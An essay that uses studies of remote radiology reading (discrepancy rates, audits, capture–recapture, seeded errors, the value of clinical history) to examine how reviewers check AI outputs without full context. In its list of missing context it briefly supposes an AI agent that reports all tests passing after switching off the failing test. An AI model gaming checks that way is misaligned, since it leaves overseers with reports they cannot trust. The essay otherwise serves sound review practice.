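# Checking AI outputs without their context: evidence from remote radiology review

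## How remote reading and second reading work

Teleradiology is the reading of medical images at a distance from the patient and the treating team, often overnight and for another hospital. The reader is a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting scans, and may work from home nearby or on another continent. In *Standards for the provision of teleradiology within the United Kingdom* (2016), the Royal College of Radiologists applies the term to first reports, expert second opinions and clinical reviews. In the United States, outsourcing of overnight reading peaked in 2010, when about half of radiology practices did it, according to Silva, Breslau and colleagues' *ACR White Paper on Teleradiology Practice* (2013). In Britain, up to 90% of National Health Service radiology departments now outsource some of their reporting, according to the consultation draft of the Royal College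 of Radiologists' *Standards for Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs)* (2026).

A second radiologist reads many of these scans, usually the next day at the patient's own hospital. Hospitals therefore have many pairs of readings of the same images, often by two people who knew different amounts about the patient. People who check the work of AI systems have a similar job, because they see an answer, a code change or a finished task but often very little of the situation it came from.

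### One scan, read twice

Adam Schaffer, a hospital doctor who also analyses malpractice claims for CRICO, the insurer of Harvard's medical institutions, gives an example of the whole process. A patient arrives at an emergency department on a Saturday night, short of breath. The doctor on duty orders a chest CT, a set of cross-sectional X-ray images, to look for a blood clot in the lungs.

Context can be lost as early as the imaging request. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, calls for the ordering doctor to provide pertinent signs and symptoms, and adds that a specific question can help. A request that reads "Short of breath, clot?" just about meets that standard, but it would omit that the patient had smoked for thirty years or had a chest scan at another hospital in the spring.

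The remote reader opens the images and the text of the request. Under the Royal College of Radiologists' teleradiology standards, the reader should also have current and previous clinical information, earlier examinations with both images and reports, and laboratory results. But the College acknowledges in *Radiology reporting networks* (2022) that teleradiologists often cannot access earlier imaging or other hospital systems. Earlier images matter because a spot on a lung that has looked the same for five years means something quite different from one that has appeared since the spring, and a single scan cannot show which it is. Silva and colleagues warn that readers without such information may be less able to tell whether a finding is important.

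A phone call could fill some of the gap, and both the British standards and the American white paper call for the remote reader to be available for one. But the reader may never have met the emergency doctor. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) add that teleradiologists working for private companies may not know how the hospital normally routes its patients, and make the hospital responsible for guarding against this.

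The remote reader now writes a deliberately narrow preliminary report, on which doctors may act at once. A radiologist interviewed in Orenstein's *Final Days for Preliminary Reads?*, a 2013 article in the trade magazine *Radiology Today*, explained that the reader has to determine why the patient came in and whether the acute problem needs treatment now, but can leave out many long-standing conditions. The main attraction is speed, since a preliminary report can reach the emergency doctor in 15 to 25 minutes. Orenstein traces the format to the first teleradiology services, whose readers often worked overseas, without earlier scans or patient histories, and could not responsibly have written more.

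Better electronic links have since made remote final reports possible. The American College of Radiology's *Practice Parameter for Radiologist Coverage of Imaging Performed in Hospital Emergency Departments* allows an off-site radiologist to issue a preliminary or final report if the hospital's bylaws permit it. A radiologist issuing a final report should have earlier scans and the medical record "when possible", which leaves a lot of room for final reports written without them.

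In Schaffer's example the remote reader finds no clot, no pneumonia and nothing else urgent. The patient feels better and goes home.

On Monday morning a hospital radiologist reads the same images and writes the final report, which confirms or replaces the first. She can usually see the patient's file and earlier scans, and she knows whom to call. She agrees that there is no clot. She also notices a small nodule in the lung, cannot tell what it is, and recommends another scan in six months to see whether it has grown.

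Her second read was open if she looked at Saturday's report before forming her own view, and independent if she worked without it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for radiology events and learning meetings* (2020) treat access to the original report as essential for second opinions in ordinary care, partly because the first reader often had more time and more local information. A signature alone is weak evidence that anyone checked the images. Silva and colleagues describe a fraud called "ghost reading", in which a radiologist signs a colleague's report without opening the images. They mention one radiologist who was convicted on 40 counts after signing thousands of reports on scans that no radiologist had viewed.

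The example goes wrong when the hospital has to communicate the correction. Under the American College of Radiology's communication standard, the hospital should report a significant change in a way that reasonably ensures the treating doctor receives it, record that it did so, and keep the preliminary report, since someone may have acted on it. But Monday's report only goes into the electronic record. The emergency doctor is off shift and may not know that a second read was coming, because the remote report already looked finished. The patient is already at home, so the second read can find a problem without changing their care. Schaffer proposes adopting the system that hospitals already run for blood tests still pending at discharge, in which a named clinician has to respond and the software confirms that the message arrived.

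The Saturday reader may get no feedback either. British guidance expects the second radiologist to tell the first about a discrepancy, but when the two work for different organisations, somebody has to set up a channel for that. Another doctor will find out half a year later whether the nodule grew.

### Discrepancies, errors and how to count them

A discrepancy is a difference between two reports on the same images, regardless of which is right. It is major if it changed, or could have changed, diagnosis or treatment. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) offers hospitals a similar working definition, but counts a change only if the treating team could already see the preliminary report. Schaffer's nodule counts as a major discrepancy because it adds a follow-up scan, although it was not urgent on Saturday night.

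An error is a report that is wrong by the reference standard, which is whatever a study accepts as the right answer. This can be what the surgeon found, what the tissue looked like under a microscope, what later scans showed, or what a panel of experts decided. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* makes the same distinction between errors and discrepancies. On Monday nobody has a reference standard for the nodule, so the discrepancy can't yet be called an error. If the nodule was a cancer and both radiologists had overlooked it, there would have been an error but no discrepancy, and comparing their reports would not have revealed it.

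Reference standards have their own weaknesses. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, notes that proof from surgery or autopsy seldom decides whether a reading was correct. Expert opinion often does, and experts who know the outcome of a case tend to believe they would have foreseen it, which is known as hindsight bias.

British guidance uses "error" in a narrower sense, for missing a finding that most radiologists should reasonably have seen, so the term implies blame. The American College of Radiology's *Radpeer Data Dictionary*, which defines the scores radiologists use to grade each other's past reports, separates blame from harm. A 2 means an understandable miss, and a 3 means a miss on something a reader should get right most of the time. An added "a" or "b" shows whether the difference is likely to matter to the patient. The wider sense of "error" is more useful for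 checking outputs, because a wrong output does harm whether or not anyone could fairly have spotted it.

Researchers can score a reader against a reference standard. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans, of which 20 contain a real problem (the figures are invented).

| | Problem present | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader reports a problem | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Reader passes the scan as clear | 4 | 72 | 76 |
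| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the reader reports, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that the reader passes as clear, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Describing a reader's accuracy takes both numbers, because someone who passed every case without looking would be right in 80 of the 100 cases, with a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

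The number of false alarms per real find also depends on how common problems are, so it can't be worked out from these two numbers alone. In the table there is one false alarm for every two real finds. If only one scan in 100 had a problem, the same reader would raise about twelve false alarms for each problem found. The ratio will also be high for anyone who reviews outputs that are mostly fine.

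A reader can also trade one measure against the other by becoming more or less willing to raise an alarm. The AUC ("area under the curve") removes that choice from the score. The reader rates how suspicious each scan looks, and the AUC is the chance that a randomly picked abnormal scan gets a higher rating than a randomly picked normal one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 20 abnormal and 80 normal scans make 1,600 pairs. If the reader gives only a yes or a no, as in the table, 1,152 pairs are in the right order and 416 are ties, so the AUC is (1,152 + 208) / 1,600, or 0.85. A reader with a high AUC can still have low sensitivity in practice, because they may rank cases well but set the threshold for an alarm too high.

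### The reviewer who sees only the result

The same measures apply when a person reviews an AI's output. The "problem" is then an error in the output, and the review's sensitivity is its catch rate, the share of errors in the reviewed outputs that the review finds.

Context, in radiology or here, is what a reviewer would need to know beyond the output itself. For AI work the missing parts may include:

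- The user's purpose. An accurate summary of a lease fails a tenant who wanted to know whether she could move out early.
- The instructions. A company may have told its chatbot to quote only the company's own prices, and a reviewer unaware of this will pass an answer that quotes a competitor's correctly.
- The files and tools used. A figure can look sound and come from last year's spreadsheet.
- The earlier steps. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, may report that all the software tests pass. The reviewer cannot tell from that whether the agent repaired the fault or switched off the failing test.
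- The consequences. The refund may have gone to the wrong customer, or the new code may have broken another team's overnight job.

Each of these roughly matches something in Schaffer's example. The purpose corresponds to the emergency doctor's question, the files to the earlier scans, the earlier steps to the patient's history, and the consequences to whether the nodule grew. The colleague to ring corresponds to the user or developer, who could explain what the task was for if the reviewer can reach them.

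In the overnight arrangement, Monday's radiologist knew more than Saturday's, but a person who checks AI work often has less information than the system had. The system had the whole conversation and the files, while the reviewer has only the final output. A closer match in medicine is the outside expert who gives a second opinion on a scan that the patient's own hospital has already reported.

The comparison with radiology cannot prove anything about AI. Radiologists read familiar kinds of images after years of training, while reviewers of AI work check prose, code and sequences of actions. Lessons from radiology therefore need to be tested on AI work before they are applied to it.

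### Three causes of a missed error

Suppose Schaffer's nodule turns out to be an early cancer. The Saturday reader could have left it unmentioned for any of three reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The reader may not have seen the abnormality. Radiologists call this a perceptual error, and *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* also calls it a "miss". The Royal College of Radiologists' 2020 standards include cases where the reader finds one abnormality and stops looking for others. A second reader, more time per case and a fixed order of search all help. The equivalent in code review is a reviewer who skims past a minus sign that should be a plus.

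The reader may instead have seen the nodule but mistaken it for an old scar. This is a cognitive error, a fault of judgement, and a second reader with the same training may well repeat it. The remedy is knowledge, which might come from a specialist, a written rule about which nodules need a follow-up scan, or a discussion between two readers who disagree. A code reviewer makes the same kind of error by reading a faulty line attentively but wrongly believing that it handles an empty file.

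The remaining possibility is that the reader saw the nodule and judged it sensibly on the available evidence, but didn't have the spring scan, which showed a clean lung and was on another hospital's system. British guidance lists inadequate, misleading or incorrect clinical information among the causes of discrepancies, and classes it as a system fault rather than a reader fault. Adding readers doesn't help if they all have the same incomplete information, so someone has to supply the missing scan. Likewise, ten engineers could approve a tidy change that deletes old customer records if none of them knows that a contract obliges the company to keep them.

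It can be hard to tell whether an error came from poor judgement or missing information. Brady reproduces a classification of radiological errors that lists failure to consult earlier scans separately from an incomplete clinical history. If the reader could have opened an earlier scan with one click but didn't, the likely cause is the reader's habits or a badly designed screen. If the reader had no access to the scan, the hospital has to provide it.

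Asking the reader afterwards is an unreliable way to identify the cause, because the nodule looks obvious once someone has pointed it out. A fairer test is to slip the case into the ordinary workload of several fresh reviewers and give only half of them the missing information. If those without it pass the case and those with it flag the problem, the original reviewer probably lacked information, and a reminder to be more careful would not help.

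## How many errors remote readers make, and how the count is taken

Teleradiology Solutions, a company in Bangalore that reads emergency scans for American hospitals, has two published error rates, one about 21 times the other. *Systematic survey of discrepancy rates in an international teleradiology service* (Agrawal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2011) reports 227 confirmed errors in 126,449 cases from 2008, or 0.18%, based on feedback from client hospitals. *Utility of contemporaneous dual read in the setting of emergency teleradiology reporting* (2017) describes a separate exercise in which radiologists read 3,779 scans twice in parallel and changed the report in 145 cases, or 3.8%. The company produced both figures itself. Its chief executive, Arjun Kalyanpur, co-authored the survey and an earlier conference report on the double reading, *Utility of Contemporaneous Dual Review in the Setting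 of Emergency Teleradiology Reporting* (Jayadeepa, Agrawal and Kalyanpur, 2011).

### Why the two rates differ

It is very unlikely that the company's readers were twenty times worse in one period than in the other. The 2008 figure included an error only if a hospital's on-site radiologist noticed a difference and chose to report it to the company, and the company then agreed that its reader was wrong. Every other case went into the total as error-free. In the double-reading exercise, every scan got a second reader, so the count did not depend on voluntary reports.

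The definitions of error also differed. Agrawal and colleagues graded cases from 0, for no error, to 5, for an error that mattered in the acute setting. Most of the confirmed errors were grade 2 or 3, meaning they were minor or important only in the long term. The 3.8% covers any error that led to a modified report. A second reader can add a small finding to a colleague's report with almost no effort, but a busy hospital radiologist may well not file a complaint about it. Case mix probably matters less. The double reading covered only two American centres over four months, and errors were more common than average in abdominal CT and in MRI of the head or spine, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

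However, the hospital radiologists of 2008 could usually look up the patient's file, so they could catch errors that came from missing information. The two readers in the parallel exercise worked for the same remote practice and probably had the same short request. The 3.8% may therefore be too low as well, because it leaves out mistakes that neither reader had the information to notice.

Agrawal and colleagues knew that hospitals underreport errors, and they corrected for it with a modified Lorenz plot. Economists use Lorenz plots to show how unevenly income is spread across households. The plots can also show how unevenly error reports are spread across hospitals, and a very uneven spread suggests that many hospitals seldom report errors. Suppose ten hospitals each send 1,000 scans, two of them report 10 errors each, and the other eight report one each (the figures are invented). The raw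 rate is 28 in 10,000, or 0.28%. If the other eight actually had as many errors as the first two reported, the real rate is about 1%. But a correction of this sort only raises the hospitals that report little to the level of those that report more, so it still leaves out errors that the latter missed.

After their correction, Agrawal and colleagues still estimated the rate of clinically significant errors at below 1%. That is compatible with the 3.8%, which includes changes of every size. They also checked 200 cases internally, but at an error rate of 1%, a sample that small would contain about two errors, too few to confirm much.

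A much larger count has the same weakness. Suzanne Chong, Tarek Hanna and colleagues analysed 5,883,980 examinations that Virtual Radiologic, a large American teleradiology company, read between 2012 and 2016. Imaging Technology News (2021) gives the totals as 8,444 major and 17,208 minor discrepancies, which works out at 0.14% and 0.29% of examinations. Hospital radiologists reported the discrepancies voluntarily, and the company's own committee decided which were major.

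With nearly six million cases, the random error is tiny, but the count still misses errors that hospitals don't report. A databank like this is more useful for comparisons, such as the higher rate of major discrepancies in advanced scans read overnight that Pearson describes in *Radiologist accuracy takes a hit overnight, especially with advanced imaging exams*. Even this comparison assumes that hospitals are equally likely to complain about day and night reports.

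Error rates tend to be in whole percents rather than tenths of a percent when reviewers work through a planned set of cases. Morozov, Guseva and colleagues (2018), in *Telemedicine-based system for quality management and peer review in radiology*, found clinically significant discrepancies in 6% of the CT and MRI studies in a programme that covered 23,199 of them. *Auditing radiology reports* suggests that a significant discrepancy rate of 2 to 3% is acceptable for CT of the body, and mentions organisations that begin a systematic review of a reader when the rate reaches about 4% on random sampling. If errors were recorded only after complaints, a reader would stay below that 4% threshold almost regardless of skill.

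A company that estimates its chatbot's error rate from user complaints has the same problem as the 2008 survey. A tenant who follows a wrong answer about her lease may never find out, or may not think to tell the company if she does. Someone has to review a sample of answers, whether or not anyone complained about them.

### Disagreements that are not the first reader's fault

Counting every difference as the first reader's error can also overstate the error rate. Timothy Platts-Mills and colleagues compared overnight remote readings with next-day hospital readings of 550 CT scans from an American trauma centre, and found 32 major discrepancies, or 5.8%. After following up the cases, they attributed only eight to misinterpretation by the remote reader. Diagnostic Imaging's *Teleradiology interpretations may differ from final reads* reports both numbers. The error rate was therefore eight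 in 550, or 1.5%, about a quarter of what a simple comparison of reports would suggest.

Even the 1.5% is uncertain, because the hospital radiologists had seen the overnight reports and may have accepted some mistakes they would have avoided on their own. The study did contradict local emergency doctors' suspicion that remote readers raised too many alarms and so caused needless admissions. Only two of the 550 scans had a major discrepancy that led to an inappropriate admission, and the hospital's own radiologists over-read about as often.

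The measured error rate can depend more on who checks the reports than on who reads the scans. *Discrepancy rates of preliminary and final reports for after-hours pediatric teleradiology interpretations* (Pfeifer and Dinh, 2021) covers 8,778 consecutive overnight reports at an American children's hospital. A local radiologist rated every report while writing the final one, so underreporting was less of a problem than in the voluntary counts. The local radiologists recorded a discrepancy in 14.4% of cases, and in 1.6% of cases they recorded one they thought would change the patient's care.

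But the rate for any discrepancy ranged from 4.8% for one local radiologist to 32.8% for another. The 15 checkers did not rate the same reports, so part of the spread could reflect different cases. These two had rated 920 and 600 reports, though, so chance alone would not explain such a large gap. Rates for the remote readers varied much less, from 8.8% to 22.4%, and the reader with the highest rate had only 49 reports. A remote reader could apparently have improved their record more by being assigned a lenient checker than by reading better. Rates for discrepancies that would change care also varied widely, from 0.2% to 5.5%.

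In France, Vendrell, Frandon and colleagues (2018) had four senior specialists reread 2,040 of the 134,169 examinations that the company TeleDiag handled over eighteen months (*Double Reading of Outsourced CT/MR Radiology Reports*). The specialists disagreed with the report in 21.4% of cases, but only 2.9% were major disagreements with possible consequences for the patient. Of the 437 disagreements, 271 were in the lowest grade, defined as a writing error without any consequence.

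The 2.9% figure can't be generalized to the other 132,000 examinations, because the specialists chose their own cases, saw the original report, and reviewed as many as they had time for. The chest specialist accounted for 48 of the 59 major disagreements, and Vendrell and colleagues mention that this specialist tended to search for unsuspected clots in the lungs. All four specialists also held shares in TeleDiag, which might have made them lenient.

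Some comparisons count organs the report doesn't mention, rather than errors. Ward's *Study casts doubt on accuracy of outsourced reports* describes a Manchester study of 192 abdominal CT reports, in which outsourced readers failed to mention the spleen, the kidneys and other organs more often than the hospital's own radiologists did. An organ left out of the report may still have been examined and found normal. The hospital's radiologists also wrote 33 of the 43 reports that used a structured template, which prompts the writer to mention each organ. A reviewer who marks down an AI's answer for being short may also be counting omissions as errors.

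### The British audit

The most informative comparison of on-site and off-site readers is a national audit that the Royal College of Radiologists ran in Britain. Howlett, Drinkwater and colleagues (2017), in *The accuracy of interpretation of emergency abdominal CT in adult patients*, collected 4,931 cases from 109 radiology departments. All the patients had abdominal pain that did not come from an injury, and had a CT scan at night or at a weekend in 2013. Each department was to submit 25 consecutive patients who went on to have open abdominal surgery and 25 who did not, which left little room for picking interesting cases. The final groups were 2,363 with surgery and 2,568 without. (The paper's abstract has these the wrong way round.)

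A consultant (in Britain, a fully qualified senior doctor) acted as auditor at each hospital. The auditor was meant to read the images without knowing what the original report said or who had written it, and only then compare the two readings. The College recommended that auditors decide possible major discrepancies with a colleague. These precautions are better than those in most of the studies above, but auditors could know what the surgeon had found, which could bias them with hindsight, and they had the original report in front of them when they graded the difference.

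| Who wrote the first report | Major discrepancy, no open surgery | Major discrepancy, open surgery | Major discrepancy, all patients | Report matched surgeon's findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site consultant | 36 of 1,471 (2.4%) | 49 of 1,263 (3.9%) | 85 of 2,734 (3.1%) | 88.9% |
| Trainee | 25 of 887 (2.8%) | 56 of 882 (6.3%) | 81 of 1,769 (4.6%) | 83.7% |
| Off-site radiologist | 11 of 210 (5.2%) | 23 of 181 (12.7%) | 34 of 391 (8.7%) | 78.9% |

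Off-site readers did worst in every column, even though they were usually at consultant level. Their numbers are small, so the 8.7% could plausibly be anything from 6% to 13%. The differences between the three groups were statistically significant for patients who had surgery and for all patients combined, but not for patients without surgery.

Howlett and colleagues estimate that the off-site risk of a major discrepancy was 2.81 times that of on-site consultants. Their tables show that consultants are the comparison group for this figure, although one sentence in their results gives it as trainees. The off-site risk was a little under twice that of trainees.

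The match with the surgeon's findings makes it less likely that auditors simply sided with local colleagues. What surgeons found did not depend on who had read the scan, and the order of the three groups was the same. Auditors also worked in the patient's own hospital, with access to the images and the patient record, so they had a fair chance of noticing if an off-site reader went wrong because an earlier scan was missing.

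The auditors judged that 51 patients (1.0%) came to harm. The most common harm was delayed surgery, which affected 24 people, and eight people had an unnecessary operation.

In 1,256 cases an on-site consultant had already written a routine second report, so the audit also shows how often routine second reading catches errors. By the auditors' standard, 95 of the first reports in this group had a major error. The second report corrected 64 of them, or about two in three, replaced another 11 with a different wrong answer, and left 20 unchanged. A hospital that only compared its own two reports would have missed the 20 unchanged errors. The second report also introduced five major errors where the first had been right. Among patients who had surgery, 14 of the 45 corrections were not available before the operation.

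Of the 38 departments that sent on-call scans to off-site readers, 22 did not routinely review the reports on site. A teleradiology company that relied on such clients for feedback would hear about very few of its mistakes.

Smaller British studies give mixed results. AuntMinnie's *Outsourced CT reads reliable even for emergency department* (2013) describes a study of more than 1,000 patients in which outsourced readers made serious misses in less than 1% of cases, a little more often than the hospital's own team. *Discrepancy Rates in Acute Abdominal CT* (Redman, Ntampakis and colleagues, 2024) compared CT reports with what surgeons found in 71 patients at Ealing Hospital in London, and the in-house reports did worse than the outsourced ones.

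Redman and colleagues give error rates of 5.6% for remote reports and 9.9% for in-house ones. They divided the four remote errors and the seven in-house errors by all 71 scans. But the remote company reported only 40 of those scans and the hospital reported the other 31, so the rates should be 10% and 23%. The in-house rate is still higher, but with eleven errors in all, the difference could easily be due to chance.

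### How much of the gap comes from missing context

Howlett and colleagues did not record which off-site readers had the patient's notes or earlier scans. In their discussion they list the lack of both among the problems of remote reading, along with excess workload, fatigue, cases outside the reader's specialty and poor communication. All are plausible causes of the gap, but the audit cannot show how much each contributed.

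Trainees working inside the hospital had fewer major discrepancies than off-site readers, despite having less experience, so a lack of seniority is unlikely to explain the off-site result. Missing context could explain it, but so could off-site readers having too many scans to get through, and the result fits both equally well. Specialist knowledge seemed to help. Among on-site consultants, those with a special interest in the digestive system had a 32% lower risk of any discrepancy than the generalists.

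The kinds of error also do not show whether readers erred because they lacked the patient's history. Of the 204 major discrepancies in first reports, 65 were missed findings and 74 were wrong diagnoses. A reader without the history might be expected to make wrong diagnoses, but so might a reader with the full history and poor judgement.

*The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* (Storjohann, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to isolating the effect of context, because the same 20 on-call radiologists at the university hospital in Greifswald, Germany, read both in-house and remote scans. For the hospital's own patients, they had earlier scans and full records. For patients at eight smaller hospitals, they had a written request and could speak to the doctor and technician there, but could not open earlier scans. A senior radiologist checked all the reports on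 the next regular day shift and made clinically important changes to 335 of 5,509 in-house reports (6.1%) and 98 of 1,700 remote ones (5.8%).

Storjohann and colleagues expected the remote reports to be less accurate, but concluded that the lack of contact with patients and treating doctors did not reduce accuracy. Their design cannot support that conclusion for errors due to missing earlier scans. The senior radiologist worked in the same hospital as the first reader and apparently could not open the smaller hospitals' earlier scans either. If a spot on the lung had appeared since an earlier scan, neither radiologist could know it was new, so both would pass it and the case would count as an agreement.

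The exclusions may also have hidden some of the value of context. The team left out reports that someone had edited before the next weekday, which removed 234 in-house reports (3.9%) and 1.2% of the remote reports. They attribute the difference to immediate clinical feedback, which led to more changes to in-house reports during the night. So the comparison probably left out some cases in which a colleague on site supplied useful information.

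Other evidence suggests that error rates depend on the reader's expertise. In *Automated triage to a virtual lung nodule clinic*, Dixon, Dattani and colleagues (2026) had a chest specialist in Bath reread 243 chest scans without seeing the original reports, then compared the two readings for lung nodules. The specialist found errors in 17 of 116 outsourced reports (15%), 7 of 80 reports by the hospital's general radiologists (9%), and none of 46 by chest specialists. The gap between the outsourced readers and the hospital's generalists could be due to chance, given the small numbers, but both groups did significantly worse than the chest specialists.

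Only four of the 24 errors in Bath were overlooked nodules. The other 20 were wrong or missing advice about follow-up, a subject specialists know well. But a chest specialist set the standard, which gave other chest specialists an advantage.

Readers who have context still make errors. TeleDiag's first readers in France had access to clinical details and earlier examinations, and the specialists recorded major disagreements in 2.9% of the cases they chose. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, a study of 993 scans that trainees read overnight, gives a rate of 5.6% for discrepancies that altered the patient's management. Several of the rates for remote readers are lower than 5.6%.

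People in the industry argue that distance is the wrong thing to blame. In *Teleradiology and malpractice*, Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2026) criticise the malpractice research of Schaffer, the doctor whose example of a missed nodule appears above. Schaffer's team found that 35.6% of teleradiology claims involved a death, compared with 19.7% of other claims. Alhasan and colleagues reply that remote readers get more strokes and serious injuries, often in the middle of the night, and that Schaffer's team did not match the cases. That is a fair objection to the comparison. But they also blame incomplete clinical records and the difficulty of reaching the treating doctor, which are forms of missing context, so a lack of information remains a possible cause even if distance is not.

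The commentary, whose co-authors include Agrawal and Kalyanpur, cites the 2008 survey in support and calls it a "systematic review" of international teleradiology services, although the survey was one company's count of its own errors.

Agrawal also found that fuller clinical histories were not associated with fewer errors in the practice's emergency work, according to Imaging Technology News (2016). That is a correlation, and doctors may well write longer histories for difficult patients. To measure what context adds, researchers have to give readers the same scans with and without it.

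### Estimating the errors that everyone missed

Comparing radiologists' reports cannot reveal errors that all of them make, but the British audit offers some evidence of such errors. The first report, the second report and the auditor agreed on 510 of the patients who had surgery. In 39 of these patients (7.6%), the surgeon found something different. Some of them may have become worse between the scan and the operation, and some conditions do not show on CT, so the 39 may not all be reading errors.

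Most people who review AI outputs have no equivalent of a surgeon's findings to check against. They can still estimate how many errors remain by using capture–recapture, a method ecologists developed to count animals. Suppose two reviewers independently check the same batch of AI outputs. Reviewer A finds 40 errors, reviewer B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists.

| | B finds it | B misses it | Total |
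|---|---|---|---|
| A finds it | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| A misses it | 10 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 30 | unknown | unknown |

Reviewers A and B have found 50 different errors between them. The number they both missed can be estimated from how many of A's finds B also caught. A found 40 errors and B caught 20 of those, so B's catch rate is about 50%. B found 30 errors in total, so if that rate holds for all errors, there are about 60. The general formula multiplies the two reviewers' totals and divides by the overlap, here 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. That leaves about 10 errors that neither reviewer has found.

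The estimate assumes that B is no more likely to catch an error because A caught it, so B must work independently. If B had read A's list and accepted everything on it, the overlap would be 40, and the formula would return the number of errors the two had already found. The formula is therefore useless with an open second read, which is how Pfeifer and Dinh's checkers worked. Somebody also has to remove false alarms from both lists. If six of B's 30 entries were not errors, and A had not listed them, the estimate should be 40 × 24 / 20, or 48.

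The formula undercounts errors when reviewers find the same ones easy, even if they work independently. Suppose there are 60 errors, 30 obvious and 30 subtle, and each reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. On average, each finds 33, and they share about 25.5 (24.3 obvious and 1.2 subtle). The formula gives 33 × 33 / 25.5, or about 43 errors instead of 60. Obvious errors make up most of the overlap, so both reviewers appear to catch a larger share of the errors than they do.

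Missing context is a worse problem for the estimate. In the earlier example, two reviewers found 40 and 30 errors, 20 of them in common, which gave an estimate of 60. If the batch holds 100 errors, but 40 of them can be recognised only with a file that neither reviewer has, such as the contract on keeping old customer records, the estimate is still 60. It is a good estimate of the errors that people with this information could find, but it leaves out the other 40, and adding a third or fourth reviewer without the file would not change that. The Greifswald readers and their checker likewise lacked the earlier scans.

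So the two reviewers should differ as much as is practical, in training and above all in what they can see. One might work from the output alone while the other has the files and the full conversation. Even then, the estimate is best treated as a minimum. But the formula can also give too high a number, if the reviewers look for different kinds of error and so share few finds. The estimate is also unstable when the overlap is small. With 10 shared errors instead of 20, it would have been 120.

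### Planting known errors

The other approach is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real outputs and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose a manager plants 20 in the same batch, and the reviewers catch 15 of them along with 50 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same 75% rate, the batch contained about 67 real errors (50 / 0.75), and they missed about 17.

Unlike capture–recapture, planting errors works with a single reviewer or with a team that discusses every case, because the manager already knows where the planted errors are. Its weakness is that it assumes planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. In the invented batch above, the reviewers had found 50 of the 100 errors, but the planted ones were too easy and made the reviewers look much better than that. Someone who has an afternoon to invent 20 mistakes will tend to change a figure, reverse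 a plus sign or misspell a name, while an AI system's own mistakes can be fluent and consistent with the rest of the page.

Real mistakes that reviewers once missed make better seeds. A radiology department can return an old scan to the worklist if a reader missed a tumour on it that was later confirmed. A software company can reuse a code change that passed review and then caused a failure. Even these mistakes are probably somewhat too easy to catch, because somebody eventually discovered them.

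Catching a few of the seeds should depend on information outside the output, such as the customer-records contract, that only half the reviewers receive. The manager should report each half's catch rate for these seeds, because an average over all 20 would hide the effect of the missing information.

Reviewers who know about the seeds may also become more careful than usual. Vendrell and colleagues suggest that TeleDiag's first readers made fewer mistakes because they knew an expert might reread their work. If the extra care doesn't last, a catch rate from one announced week will be too high for the rest of the year. Adding a few seeds at a time throughout the year avoids this, but it takes longer to collect enough for a reliable figure. The manager also has to keep a list of every seed and remove each one before the outputs reach a user.

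## What reviewers gain from knowing the clinical history

Researchers have given radiologists the same images with and without the patient's history since at least 1963. In the usual experiment, a few readers read a set of images twice, weeks or months apart so that they forget the cases, and see the clinical history only once. Because the patients and readers are the same both times, differences between patients or between readers can't explain a change in accuracy, as they could in the comparisons of remote and on-site reading.

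Three reviews of these experiments found that the history usually helps. *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) covered 16 articles. Accuracy improved overall and did not fall significantly in any of them. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) covered 20 studies, 16 of them about accuracy, and counted two that found no change. Yapp and colleagues (2022) covered 22 studies. Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* reports that 15 of these found better performance with the history, six found no significant change and one found a decline.

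The three reviews probably share many experiments, though, so they are not independent confirmations. Of the 20 studies in Castillo and colleagues' review, 13 appeared before Loy and Irwig finished their search at the end of 2003. The experiments were also often weak. Castillo and colleagues scored each of the 20 on a nine-point checklist for bias, and the median was 4.

Six of Loy and Irwig's 16 articles used plausible histories that researchers had made up, and the benefit was larger in those six than in the articles that used actual histories. A researcher who invents a history is likely to include the fact that matters, which an emergency doctor in a hurry may leave out.

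### When the history matters most

In *Impact of clinical history on film interpretation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 1992), six trainees and two qualified radiologists read X-rays from 109 patients, about half of them normal. Their average AUC rose from 0.75 without the history to 0.84 with the request and the patient's chart. But every reader saw the films without the history first, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from remembering the films from a month earlier.

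In *The importance of clinical details when reporting accident and emergency radiographs*, Rickett, Finlay and Jagger (1992) showed five radiologists and two emergency doctors 50 sets of X-rays, 30 with subtle fractures and 20 without. Half of the sets came with the history and the exact site of the injury. Six months later, the doctors saw all the sets again, with the details given for the other half. Their accuracy was 72.3% without the details and 80.3% with them.

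All of this gain came from the fractures, where accuracy rose from 68.1% to 81.4%. The percentages imply that the readers were right about the injury-free sets in 110 of 140 readings both with and without the details. With the details, then, they correctly diagnosed 28 more fractures without raising more false alarms, which suggests they had not simply become more willing to diagnose a fracture.

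Sarwar and colleagues (2014) found a similar but smaller benefit in an experiment that Castillo and colleagues describe. Seven readers looked for subtle fractures on 226 foot X-rays, with or without a drawing that marked where the foot hurt most. The drawing raised sensitivity from 67% to 73%, left specificity almost unchanged, and cut the average reading time from 53 seconds to 50.

The history adds much less when a sign is easy to see. Cooperstein and colleagues (1990) had five radiologists read 247 chest X-rays, and the history did not significantly change how well they found lung nodules, collapsed lungs or interstitial disease, a diffuse change in the lung tissue. In a 1988 experiment by Berbaum and colleagues, a tentative diagnosis helped readers find complex lesions in the chest but not simple nodules. *Impact of clinical history on chest radiograph interpretation* (2012) reports that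 six raters looking for signs of pneumonia identified fluid around the lungs consistently with or without the history. They agreed less about air bronchograms, airways that show up as dark branches against filled lung, but the history raised their agreement from 0.32 to 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

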